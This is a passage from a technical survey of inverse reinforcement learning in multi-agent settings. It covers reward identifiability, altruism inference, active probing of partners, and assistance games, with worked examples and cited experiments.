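Soft responses narrow the feasible set. Freihaut and Ramponi return to the stag hunt with one hunter whose inverse temperature is 0.5 and another whose inverse temperature is 1. In equilibrium they hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time. Let $u$ be how much more stag pays than hare when the other hunts stag, and $v$ how much more hare pays than stag when the other hunts hare. Each hunter's log-odds, divided by the inverse temperature, give one equation:

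$$0.89u-0.11v=2.58,\qquad 0.78u-0.22v=2.14 .$$

The solution is approximately $u=3$ and $v=1$, the true values. Alternative A has $v=-1$ and alternative B has $v=-9$, so the observer can rule out both. The observer still can't determine the four payoffs, because adding the same amount to both of a hunter's payoffs when the other hunts hare would change neither $u$ nor $v$. The calculation also works only if the two hunters differ in how noisy they are. If they had the same inverse temperature and chose stag equally often, the two equations would be identical.

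Soft responses do not always give a game a unique equilibrium, although Freihaut and Ramponi say they do. One player's soft response to a fixed policy is always unique, as Bergerault and colleagues note. The equilibrium is also unique when one player's gain is the other's loss, and in any game where the players are noisy enough to react only weakly to each other, as the two hunters above are. But the same stag hunt has three quantal response equilibria if both hunters have the same inverse temperature and it exceeds about 3.6. The two equilibria described earlier for the soup game with β = 4 are examples.

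The equations hold for whichever equilibrium the players have reached, even if the game has several. But to test a candidate reward or predict play in a new setting, the observer must also know which equilibrium to expect.

Even with soft responses, the observer may also need more data when some actions are rare. Freihaut and Ramponi give an upper bound on the data needed for a Markov game, assuming that the observer can query a simulator for any state and joint action. The bound grows with $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely action. If that probability falls from 10% to 1%, the bound becomes 10,000 times larger. It also grows with the number of joint actions, so each additional player multiplies it.

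### How much variation is needed

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer can check in advance whether play determines the weights. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this check for two players with opposed interests who play a quantal response equilibrium. If one player has $m$ actions and the other has $n$, comparing each player's actions with a reference action for that player gives $m+n-2$ linear equations for the $d$ weights. The play determines the weights if and only if the matrix of these equations has *rank* $d$, meaning that $d$ of the equations are independent.

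Take a penalty shoot-out in training where a goal on the left counts for $x$ points and a goal on the right for $y$. The goalkeeper saves any shot on the side she dives to and tries to keep the score down. Both players have β = 1. If $x=3$ and $y=1$, the kicker shoots left 51% of the time and the goalkeeper dives left 74% of the time, which gives

$$0.26x-0.74y=0.04,\qquad 0.51x-0.49y=1.04 .$$

The only solution is $x=3$ and $y=1$. Judging by the kicker's nearly even choices alone, the two sides would seem about equally attractive. Most of the information about the points comes from the goalkeeper.

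The equations must be independent as well as numerous enough. If a goal counts the same on both sides, both players choose each side half of the time, and both equations reduce to $x=y$, so a goal could be worth 1 point or 100. For such cases, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of weights that fit. This rank condition also explains the result in the soup game, where one machine policy left a line of possible values and a different policy reduced it to a point.

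In a task that unfolds over time, the observer has to deal with averaging and shaping together. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study this problem for competing firms, assuming that the discount factor and the form of the noise are known. They prove that two kinds of variation are needed and that more of one can't replace the other:

- Changes in other players' policies reveal how a player's reward depends on their actions. In a kitchen, this means watching the cook with machines that behave differently.
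- Changes in the effects of actions distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. This means watching her in a kitchen where the same actions lead to different results.

If the reward may depend in any way on the state and on everyone's actions, the observer needs at least two sets of transition probabilities. The number of policies needed is at least

$$E=\left\lceil\frac{MK-1}{M-1}\right\rceil ,$$

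where $M$ is the number of states, the brackets mean rounding up, and $K$ is the number of independent features that describe how the reward depends on the others' joint action. Suppose the kitchen has 100 states and the machine has four actions. If nothing is known about how these matter to the cook, $K$ is 4 and the observer needs five machine policies. If it matters to her only whether the machine is in her way, $K$ is 2 and three policies are enough. With a restriction of this kind, a single kitchen can also be enough. Liu and Lin prove that two suitable kitchens and $E$ suitable policies determine the reward up to one constant.

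These policies can satisfy the rank condition even if they are nearly identical, such as fetching onions 50%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time, but an observer would then need an enormous amount of data to tell them apart. If the differences between policies become ten times smaller, the observer needs about 100 times as much data, or about 10,000 times as much if the cook's reward depends on what two partners do jointly. The partners' noise is independent, so their joint effect shows up only when both policies change, and the product of two small changes is very small.

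Liu and Lin used airline data covering 2,204 combinations of route and quarter to examine what American Airlines' entry decisions reveal about its payoffs when Southwest is also present. Southwest was active in 95.4% of these cases, so there was little variation to learn from. Even the best measured of the formally identified contrasts that depended on Southwest had an interval 52.7 log-odds units wide, compared with a range of 8.9 for the observed behaviour. They estimate that shrinking the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information. A kitchen helper has the same problem if it watches a cook whose partner almost always does the same thing.

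### Own interest or concern for others

Even if the observer could determine a player's whole reward, it might not know whose interests the reward reflects. Suppose a cook behaves as if clearing the counter were worth 1 to her, and a clear counter is worth 2 to her partner. She may value it at 1 for herself and give her partner's reward no weight. She may be indifferent to the counter but give her partner's reward half the weight of her own. Or she may dislike the job, valuing it at −1, and weight both rewards equally. All three cases satisfy $x+2\lambda=1$, where $x$ is the value she places on clearing the counter for herself and $\lambda$ is the weight she gives her partner's reward relative to her own.

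Observing her with a partner who never uses the counter can separate the two, because clearing it is then worth only $x$ to her. If she behaves as if it were worth 0, then $x=0$ and λ = 0.5.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this reasoning into a general method. In a group $g$ of $n$ agents, agent $i$ tries to maximise

$$R_i=r_i+\lambda_i\,\bar r_{-i}.$$

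The *intrinsic reward* $r_i$ is what the agent wants for itself, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average intrinsic reward of the other $n-1$ agents, and $\lambda_i$ is the agent's altruism. An agent with $\lambda_i = 0$ is selfish. An agent with $\lambda_i = 1$ gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own, and one with $\lambda_i = -1$ wants to harm them as much as it wants to benefit itself. The game is purely competitive if every agent has $\lambda_i = -1$, because the resulting rewards add up to zero, and purely cooperative if every agent has $\lambda_i = n-1$, because they all share one reward.

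Psychologists describe a similar trade-off as *social value orientation*, an angle ω that weights a person's own outcome by cos ω and the other person's by sin ω. An angle of 0° means selfishness and 45° means equal concern. For two people, this corresponds to λ = tan ω, apart from the overall scale. Behaviour on the road can leave this trade-off unclear, since a driver who slows down when another car is merging may be considerate or may simply prefer a larger gap.

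If the agents play a quantal response equilibrium and the observer sees only one group, Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that intrinsic rewards remain ambiguous up to shaping, even when the observer knows everyone's altruism. Their main theorem concerns $n+1$ agents, each seen in two different groups. It gives the exact condition under which play determines every agent's altruism exactly and its intrinsic reward up to a constant. The condition is that the groups $g$ and $g'$ must create sufficiently different induced environments for the agent. Suppose two potentials φ and φ′ change its reward in the same way:

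$$\varphi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{g}[\varphi(s')\mid s,a]=\varphi'(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{g'}[\varphi'(s')\mid s,a]\quad\text{for all } s,a .$$

Only constant potentials satisfy this. In the hob example, the observer can't detect the bonus of 4.5 if the partner turns on the heat half the time, but can if the partner always does. For tasks done in pairs, three cooks who work in all three possible pairs may be enough.

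This is compatible with Liu and Lin's requirement that the effects of actions change as well as the partners' policies, because Villin and Dimitrakakis, unlike Liu and Lin, assume an intrinsic reward that depends only on the state and the agent's own action. A change in the machine's policy exposed the false bonus under the same assumption.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and that each is equally altruistic towards everyone. The first assumption fails for a cook who has just met her partner, and the second for one who goes out of her way only for her friends. If a partner doesn't care what happens, an agent's altruism towards that partner doesn't change its behaviour, so the weight it gives to altruism can't be inferred from their play. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the condition on the groups is difficult to check in practice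 and recommend combining whatever groups are available.

Their preferred method has two steps. It first estimates from the recordings which policies each group is likely to have followed. It then considers candidate values for the intrinsic rewards and altruism, and works out the soft response $\sigma_i$ that each agent would make to the others' estimated policies. A candidate is more probable if these responses are close to the estimated policies $\pi_i$. The gap between them is

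$$\Delta=\max_i\sum_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\sigma_i(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The candidate's probability is proportional to its prior probability times $\exp(-c\Delta)$, where $c$ sets how strictly the method expects near-optimal play. An alternative version measures how much an agent could gain from a best response instead. A third, direct method computes the full equilibrium for every candidate. Villin and Dimitrakakis take that equilibrium to be unique, which the stag hunt shows isn't guaranteed, but the two-step method doesn't need this because it only compares policies with responses.

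They tested the methods on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four simulated agents could form four different groups of three. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either spread over the four groups or all from one. The table shows the error in the inferred altruism, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
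|---|---|---|
| Two-step, soft-response gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Two-step, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 |

The preferred method's error was almost 15 times smaller with four groups than with one. MAMQL and MA-AIRL, which Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted to the altruism model, can use only one group, so the fair comparison is with the preferred method's one-group error of 0.352. The direct method did surprisingly well with one group. It assumed that players choose actions in exactly the way that had generated the recordings, and its prior assumptions may have helped it choose among rewards that the recordings did not rule out. It was less reliable in games with four players, where its accuracy declined as the number of recordings grew. In those games, spreading the recordings over five groups was enough to make the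 two-step method much more accurate. Using more groups left fewer recordings for each, which cancelled some of the benefit.

### When ambiguity matters for coordination

A machine can coordinate well without identifying the true reward, as long as it makes the right choices. Bergerault and colleagues therefore measure ambiguity by the loss it causes. A leader commits to the policy that would be best if the inferred reward were correct, and the loss is how much less it earns than it could have earned if it had used the true reward. They had already shown that watching a partner's responses to one fixed policy can leave this loss high. But some ambiguities never cause a loss, including any constant added to the reward.

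Other ambiguities matter only for some purposes. If the machine has its own goal and only needs to predict the cook, it doesn't need to know that she dislikes the extractor fan, because the fan doesn't affect her choice between pot and bowl. If the machine is supposed to maximise her reward, as in an assistance game, it does need to know, because it could predict all her choices and still run the fan all evening.

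Freihaut and Ramponi use a different measure, the *Nash imitation gap*, which is the most any player could gain in the true game by deviating alone from the learned policies. This is a reasonable test for competitors, but it is too lenient for partners. Two hunters who always hunt hare have a gap of zero, although they each earn 1 and could each earn 3. Barbara and colleagues, citing Freihaut and Ramponi, also warn that an equilibrium computed from nearly correct rewards may perform arbitrarily badly in the true game unless further conditions hold.

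Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the consequences for a partner more directly, in a simulated kitchen based on Overcooked. Three chefs work in shifts of two. One gets a reward for delivering dishes, another for cooking, and the third for both. All are slightly antisocial, with an altruism level λ between −0.25 and 0. The researchers inferred the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recordings, then replaced one chef with a machine. They gave the machine the inferred intrinsic rewards and set its altruism to values from −8 to 8. The remaining chef pursued its own true reward. The researchers compared the reward that chef received with what it would have received beside a machine given the true rewards.

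| Method | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the partner's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two-step, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 0.548 |

With recordings of all three pairs, the machine affected its partner almost exactly as intended, even at levels of altruism far outside those in the recordings. With MAMQL's rewards, making the machine more altruistic did not help the partner and sometimes left it worse off, because the machine's estimate of what the other chef wanted was wrong. The ambiguity therefore caused problems in this task, and watching the chefs with different partners removed most of them.

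Both experiments used only recordings of simulated agents that followed the assumed model of choice and had a fixed level of altruism. A real chef may be spiteful to one colleague and kind to another, and the method would then have to attribute the difference to what the chef wants for itself.

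## Can an agent choose its own behaviour so as to learn its partner's reward?

The chefs' rewards became clear only because the recordings happened to show each chef with different partners. A machine that takes part in the task can create this variety itself by changing its own policy and watching how its partner responds.

A self-driving car may need to change lanes without knowing whether the driver in the next lane is patient or in a hurry. Suppose the two are equally likely. While the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver keep the same speed, so the car learns nothing about which kind she is. If it edges towards the line, a patient driver slows down 80% of the time and a hurried one 20%. Seeing her slow down raises the probability that she is patient from 50% to 80%, and seeing her do so again when the car edges over a second time raises it to 94%. Edging over is an *information-gathering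 action*, which an agent chooses at least partly for what its partner's response will reveal. The action also has a downside, much of which falls on the driver who has to brake.

### Interactive inverse reinforcement learning

Kleine Büning and colleagues study this problem in their cooperative game, in which the machine never observes what the pair earns. Their basic algorithm assumes that the human responds optimally and that the machine sees her whole policy afterwards. Each episode has four steps:

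1. The machine commits to a policy $\pi_1$ and shows it to the human.
2. The human responds with a policy $\pi_2$ that is optimal in the induced environment.
3. The machine works out which rewards would make that response optimal, and adds this to its constraints from earlier episodes.
4. The machine picks a reward that satisfies all the constraints, computes the best joint policy under it, and commits to its own half of that policy in the next episode.

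The constraints come from Ng and Russell's optimality test, applied to the induced environment. They are linear in the reward, so a linear program can find a reward that fits every episode so far. Many rewards usually fit, so the program selects one by maximising a randomly weighted sum of the state rewards. If the result is a constant reward, which is useless, the program is run again with new weights.

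In the soup game, a human who always makes the best choice fetches onions if the machine does so 90% of the time. This shows that tomato soup is worth at most nine times as much as onion soup. If the machine fetches onions half of the time, she fetches tomatoes, which shows that tomato soup is worth at least as much as onion soup. These bounds are far apart, but the machine can already work out from them what to fetch.

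The algorithm might never try the second policy, though, because it does whatever would be best if its current guess were right, without considering what it would learn. After the first response, a guess that favours onion soup still fits. The machine then commits to onions, and the human fetches onions too, because onion soup is better than none. The machine expected this response under its wrong guess, so it learns nothing. If its next guess favours tomato soup, it commits to tomatoes, the human fetches tomatoes too, and again it learns nothing. It could alternate between the two soups indefinitely.

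Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the machine's average *regret*, its shortfall from the best possible commitment, falls to zero under a condition that excludes such cases. Whenever a wrong reward leads to a joint policy that isn't truly optimal, the human must have a best response to the machine's part of that policy that would be a mistake under the wrong reward. She must also choose at random between equally good responses, so that she eventually gives one that reveals the error. The soup game fails this condition. A maze seems more likely to satisfy it, since a human reveals the error immediately by heading for a different corner from the one the machine expected.

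### What one episode can establish

A machine with enough control over the environment could in principle learn everything from a single response. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the machine can induce any transition probabilities it likes, and the human responds optimally, there is a machine policy with an optimal response that fits only the true reward and its *positive affine transformations*. These are the rewards that result from multiplying the true reward by a positive number and adding a constant, neither of which affects the best joint policy. (Constant rewards fit as well, as they always do.)

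The proof works by offering the human choices between things she values equally. In two different situations in the soup game, the machine could offer her a choice between guaranteed onion soup and a one-in-three chance of tomato soup. If she takes the onion soup in one situation and the gamble in the other, she must value them equally. Tomato soup must then be exactly three times as good as onion soup, if having no soup counts as zero. A third choice, between options of clearly different value, shows that she likes soup rather than dislikes it.

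However, the machine must already know that tomato soup is worth three times as much before it can know to offer a one-in-three chance. It can therefore use the theorem to check a guess in one episode, but not to find the right guess. The human must also break ties as the design requires. If she took the onion soup both times, the machine would learn only that tomato soup is worth at most three times as much. Kleine Büning and colleagues themselves call the assumption of unlimited control very strong.

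### Partners who make mistakes

Kleine Büning and colleagues use a version of Bayesian IRL when the partner is noisy and the machine can't see the partner's whole policy. The machine starts with prior beliefs about both the reward and β, and updates them after each episode. It then samples from the updated distribution and plans with the average reward and average β.

Planning is also harder with a noisy partner. Suppose the human can fetch tomatoes, which give soup worth 3, or onions, which give soup worth 1 if the machine then helps and nothing otherwise. With β = 1, a machine that commits to helping earns the pair 2.76 on average. One that commits to refusing earns 2.86, because the human then fetches tomatoes 95% of the time instead of 88%. But once she has fetched onions, helping is better. The best commitment depends on where the episode starts, so there may be no policy that is best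 from every state, which is what standard dynamic programming looks for. Kleine Büning and colleagues use an approximation that keeps separate value estimates for the machine and the human. In their tests, a machine using it earned more than one that played its half of the best joint policy, especially when the human was very noisy.

They tested both versions of Interactive IRL on Maze-Maker, the task with the cart and the locked doors. The grid is 7 by 7 cells, and each of the three hidden rewards disappears once the pair collects it, which gives 49 × 8 = 392 states. The cart goes where the human steers it 80% of the time and otherwise moves to a random neighbouring cell. The baseline was ordinary IRL, using only the human's responses to the machine's first, randomly chosen policy.

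With optimal responses, Interactive IRL had much lower regret than the baseline after only a few episodes. This was an easy test, because further episodes under the baseline's one policy could add no information. With noisy responses (β = 10), both methods kept receiving new trajectories. The baseline improved with more data, but trajectories recorded under new policies were considerably more informative. Results were similar on random decision problems with 200 states.

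These experiments show that it helps to see a partner respond to several policies. No baseline picked a new policy at random in each episode, so it is unclear whether the algorithm chose those policies well.

### Choosing a policy for what it reveals

With a perfectly rational partner, the machine has to search for the policies at which her choice changes. In the worst case, existing methods of this kind need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the game. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem is easier with a noisy follower, because noisy choices also reveal how strong a preference is. If the leader, here the machine, has $m$ actions and can see the follower's exact choice probabilities, $m$ linearly independent policies are enough to determine everything about the follower's payoffs that affects its behaviour,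 no matter how many actions the follower has. In the soup game, the machine has two actions, and two policies determined both values.

If the leader sees only the actions that the follower happens to take, it needs a number of rounds of the order of

$$\frac{m\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of follower actions, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. The quantity ρ depends on how noisy the follower is, and is typically of the order of $1/n$.

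Wu, Fang and colleagues cite earlier experiments with people that estimated β at between 4 and 16 for payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with one estimate at 7.6. At β = 7.6, a person chooses the worse of two options 32% of the time when its payoff is 0.1 lower, but only about once in 2,000 choices when it is 1 lower. A machine therefore learns little from offering people obvious choices.

Such mistakes can also matter a great deal to the leader. In one of their example games, the follower gets 1 from its second action and 0.9 from its first, whatever the leader does. A leader who expects perfect rationality assumes the follower will take the second action, and so chooses the option that earns 1.1 in that case. But that option earns −99 if the follower takes the first action. With β = 7.6, it would lose the leader about 31 per round on average, while the other option would earn about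 32.

To choose informative policies, the machine needs a measure of what a response would teach it. The usual one is *Fisher information*. Write the partner's reward as a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights ω, and let $\psi(b)$ be the average features of her action $b$ under the machine's policy $\pi_1$. For a soft response, the information in one choice is then

$$\mathcal I_{\pi_1}(\omega)=\beta^2\,\mathrm{Cov}_b\big[\psi(b)\big],$$

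where the covariance is over her possible choices. Information is high when her options differ a lot in their features and the machine can't easily predict which one she will take.

The table applies this to the original soup game with β = 1. Onion soup is already known to be worth 1, and the machine is estimating what tomato soup is worth. The last column gives the number of rounds it needs to reach a standard error of 0.5.

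| Machine fetches onions | Human fetches onions | Earnings per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 73% | 0.73 | no number is enough |
| 90% | 65% | 0.69 | about 1,750 |
| 50% | 27% | 1.23 | 81 |
| 30% | 14% | 1.84 | 67 |
| never | 5% | 2.86 | 89 |

Fetching more tomatoes makes the human's choice depend more on what tomato soup is worth, but it also makes her choice more predictable. The machine learns most about that value by fetching onions about 30% of the time. Always fetching tomatoes is almost as informative and earns much more. A machine that already favours tomatoes therefore has little need to probe in this game, but one that has settled on onions must probe to discover its mistake.

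Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, use Fisher information to choose the leader's actions. After each round, the leader finds the parameters that make the follower's responses so far most probable, then takes the action that would be most informative if those parameters were right. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true parameters.

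With several unknowns, the information is a matrix, and the leader needs a single number to maximise. One criterion Chen and colleagues consider is the trace, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The trace would be a poor criterion in the soup game if neither soup's value were known. At the true values, it is largest when the machine always fetches onions, so the machine would estimate the value of onion soup more and more precisely but learn nothing about tomato soup. Chen and colleagues' assumptions exclude such games by requiring every response to carry some information about every unknown parameter.

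### Learning enough to commit well

Bergerault and colleagues also use Fisher information, but they judge an inferred reward by how much the leader loses from choosing its commitment based on that reward. This loss accounts for how the follower would respond to each policy the leader could commit to, whereas the Nash imitation gap holds the other player's behaviour fixed. A reward is *strategically identifiable* if the data let the leader make this loss arbitrarily small, even if they don't determine the exact reward.

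Data from a single policy can fail this test, as in the example of two follower rewards that look the same under one policy. Changing the policy once removes the ambiguity. Suppose that β = 1 and the leader has been choosing its two actions equally often. If it now always plays its first action, the follower takes the leader's preferred action 62% of the time under one reward and 38% under the other. After 51 rounds, the leader can infer the reward from the action the follower took more often and be right about 96% of the time.

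Most games have more than two candidate rewards, so Bergerault and colleagues developed an algorithm that chooses the changes of policy. It begins with a warm-up, in which the leader plays a fixed schedule of actions that covers every feature the follower could reveal a preference about. The leader then repeats three steps. It estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, picks a new policy using the estimate $\hat\omega$, and observes one response. The policy it picks is the one that maximises

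$$\operatorname{tr}\big(G^{-1}\,\mathcal I_{\pi}(\hat\omega)\big),$$

where $G$ is the information collected so far. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ gives more weight to whatever the leader knows least about.

This rule avoids the trap in the soup game. After many rounds in which the machine fetched onions 90% of the time, it knows the combination $0.9x-0.1y$ well but little else. If its current estimate is (2/3, 0), then under the rule it fetches tomatoes every time. If the estimate were right, the human would then pick at random. But she fetches tomatoes 95% of the time, and the machine soon drops the estimate.

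Bergerault and colleagues prove that, after $K$ rounds of this following a long enough warm-up, the loss is at most of the order of $d/\sqrt K$ with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better as $K$ grows. For $d\ge 32$ and $K\ge 4d$, there is a game in which every algorithm's expected loss, for some possible reward, is at least

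$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac dK},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward that the leader can get. In that game, only one of the leader's $d$ actions has any influence on the follower, the influence is slight, and the leader has to find out which action it is. Halving the loss takes about four times as many rounds in both results, but the guarantee grows with $d$ and the lower bound only with its square root.

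### The anti-poaching test

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, from a benchmark built on recorded elephant movements. The leader is a ranger team that chooses among 23 patrol schedules, and the follower is a poacher who chooses one of 23 locations. The poacher values locations with many animals, but full patrol coverage cuts a location's value by two-thirds. The algorithm was given the three terms that determine the reward (the number of animals, patrol coverage and the product of the two) and had to learn their weights.

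Two baselines also interacted with the poacher. One committed to a new random patrol policy each round, and the other kept to a single random policy. Three more had the considerable advantage of learning from experts who already played optimally or in equilibrium, which requires someone to have solved the game first. After up to 1,600 poacher actions, the active algorithm roughly matched or beat all five. For the original patrol objective, its results differed only slightly from those of the best method that learned from experts. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers reused the learned reward for ten other patrol objectives, such as protecting particular areas. This fits the idea that a fixed expert shows only how the poacher responds to one policy, while a new objective calls for a different policy.

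The guarantee doesn't cover the experiment, however. The warm-up it requires grows exponentially with β and with the size of the weights. For the values in this simulation, the leading term comes to nearly 100,000 rounds before constants and logarithms. The experiment used either 50 warm-up rounds or none, and the choice made little difference. The theory may be too pessimistic here. The simulated poachers also chose their locations by exactly the soft response that the algorithm assumed, and the algorithm was given their β.

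### What probing costs

These studies account differently for losses incurred while learning. Kleine Büning and colleagues count the regret of every policy their machine plays, including poor commitments in early episodes. In Chen and colleagues' second method, the leader weighs information against its own costs. They prove that the method converges to the leader's best commitment when costs are quadratic, and in their simulations it converged faster than a method without active exploration. Bergerault and colleagues measure only the loss of the final commitment, so their analysis ignores any loss incurred while probing.

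In another of their test games, a leader who always acts on its current belief can miss the best action. Only one of the leader's actions reveals anything about the follower. That action earns 1 if the follower chooses its second option and 0 otherwise, while every other action earns a certain 0.75. A follower who cares about the outcome chooses the second option 88% of the time, so the informative action is the best one. But a leader who starts out believing that the follower is indifferent expects only 0.5 from it, and will never try it if it always acts on that belief. The active algorithm found the informative action quickly. Leaders who chose policies at random did worse, and the gap widened as the number of actions grew.

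In this game the follower did care. If it had been indifferent, the leader would have lost 0.25 on every probe. If the two cases are equally likely and the leader probes 20 times, which is enough to tell them apart about 97% of the time, its expected loss is 2.5. The expected gain is about 0.065 per round, because the leader earns an extra 0.13 in half of the cases. Probing is therefore worthwhile only if the two will play for about 40 rounds or more. A machine that meets a person only once may do better to act on its best guess.

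An agent that experiments to learn its partner's reward can harm others. The algorithm for the rangers, for example, is free to choose any mixture of patrols, including one that leaves a herd unguarded to test whether poachers come. In a real park, someone would have to limit which patrols it may try.

### What probing assumes about the partner

All four studies used simulated partners. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave tests in real applications to future work. A human partner could violate several of the methods' assumptions.

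The most important is probably that the partner knows about each change of policy. A cook can't see that the machine has gone from fetching onions 90% of the time to 50%. She has to infer it from what the machine brings, and this takes many rounds. Until she notices, she will go on fetching onions 65% of the time. A machine that assumes she has already adapted will combine the equations

$$0.9x-0.1y=0.6,\qquad 0.5x-0.5y=0.6,$$

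and conclude that onion soup is worth 0.6 to her and tomato soup −0.6. She actually likes tomato soup three times as much as onion soup. If the machine had kept to one policy, it would at least have known that several answers were possible. Varying its policy has given it a single wrong answer.

Probes that the partner can see avoid this problem. In Chen and colleagues' game, the follower observes the leader's action before responding, much as a driver can see a car edging over without knowing how often it does so. Even then, a driver who doesn't slow down may be in a hurry or may not have been looking. The machine could also announce its policy, or wait after each change until its partner's behaviour settles, though waiting makes every probe take longer.

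The methods also assume that the partner responds afresh each time, with the same reward and the same amount of noise. Habit makes a person respond too little to a new policy, which leads to the same error as if she had not noticed it. Someone who gets better at the task will seem to have stronger preferences later, because a larger β and larger rewards have the same effect on a soft response. The reward itself may also change, as when a person who has had tomato soup four nights running wants something else. A machine could check for such changes by occasionally returning to an earlier policy and seeing whether the human responds to it differently.

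Finally, none of the methods allows for a partner who objects to being probed. In their models, the human cares about the soup she gets and not about why the machine brought the wrong ingredient. A real cook may tire of a partner that keeps changing its habits, and start working around it or stop cooperating. The machine would then learn how she treats an unreliable partner, which may be a poor guide to how she would treat a reliable one. She may also realise that the machine is testing her and change her behaviour to influence what it concludes.

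## What changes when the partner knows that it is being learned from?

A cook who realises that the machine is learning from her has a reason to help it learn, even if some of her soups turn out worse as a result. A machine that accounts for this can infer more from each of her actions. Assistance games model both the cook's teaching and the machine's learning.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a Markov game with a shared reward and a set Θ of possible reward parameters. The reward $r(s,a,b;\theta)$ depends on the state, the machine's action $a$, the human's action $b$ and the parameter θ. At the start, θ is drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. Both players see the state and each other's actions. The machine does not see the rewards and must choose its actions based only on past states and actions.

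A machine that shares the human's reward should satisfy her desires without adopting them as its own. If it infers that she wants coffee, it should make her some, not want a cup itself. The game gives no separate bonus for teaching or learning, so both are worthwhile only because a better-informed machine earns more reward for the pair.

To find the best pair of policies, imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the human a *decision rule* δ, which lists an action for every possible θ. The human looks up her own θ and acts. The coordinator then updates the probability μ of each θ:

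$$\mu'(\theta)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\mu(\theta) & \text{if } \delta(\theta)=b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If she wants either soup or salad and follows the rule "pot for soup, bowl for salad", the machine learns which one she wants in a single step. It learns nothing if she reaches for the knife in either case, but the chopping may get done sooner. The coordinator has to weigh the information gained against the time saved. Its problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker can't see the whole state and acts on probabilities instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies needs only the current state and μ, not the full history of play. The problem is exponentially easier than planning for a team whose members all keep receiving private information.

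However, the coordinator is imaginary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in reality nobody can give the human a rule and make her follow it.

### Why working as if alone is poor teaching

In their main example, the human and the machine take one turn each. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

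A human who acts as if she were alone makes two of whichever item she values more, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A machine that expects this will respond to two staples by making 90 staples, and to one of each by making 50 of each. Now suppose that θ is 0.49:

| Human makes | Value of her items | Machine makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
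| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the machine's. In general, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Acting as if she were alone is therefore not her best response to a machine that assumes she does so. The machine's responses are still optimal after she changes her policy, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

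The pair earns 69 on average when she acts as if alone and 69.27 when she teaches. The gain is small here because she changes her action for only 11% of the possible values of θ. Even a machine that knew θ from the start would raise the average only to 69.28, so her single action conveys nearly all the useful information about θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a longer lesson. A human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time, and the robot then starts from a random position and acts alone. The reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known location. The robot learns the weights by maximum entropy IRL, which matches feature counts. An instructive human therefore chooses a path τ that balances reward against how typical its feature counts are of her weights:

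$$\max_\tau\;\; \phi(\tau)^\top\theta-\eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ contains the feature counts of the path, $\phi_\theta$ contains the counts the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much she cares about teaching. In one example, an expert demonstrator went straight to the best location and stayed there, so the robot learned little about other locations. The instructive demonstrator visited both good locations. Over 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot inferred the reward more accurately and learned better policies from instructive demonstrations. They worked best when the robot expected the human to be moderately noisy. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between rewards that share the same best path. The simulated teacher knew exactly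 which learning algorithm the robot used, but a real teacher would have to guess.

### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic machines

In this literature, a *literal* human acts as if she were alone, and a *pedagogic* human chooses her actions partly for what the machine will infer from them. When interpreting her actions, a literal machine assumes that she is literal, and a *pragmatic* machine assumes that she is pedagogic.

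The difficulty is circular. The best action for the human depends on how the machine will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on what she would have done with each possible objective. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solve for both together. In their version, the human sees the machine's action before she chooses, and her choice is a soft response:

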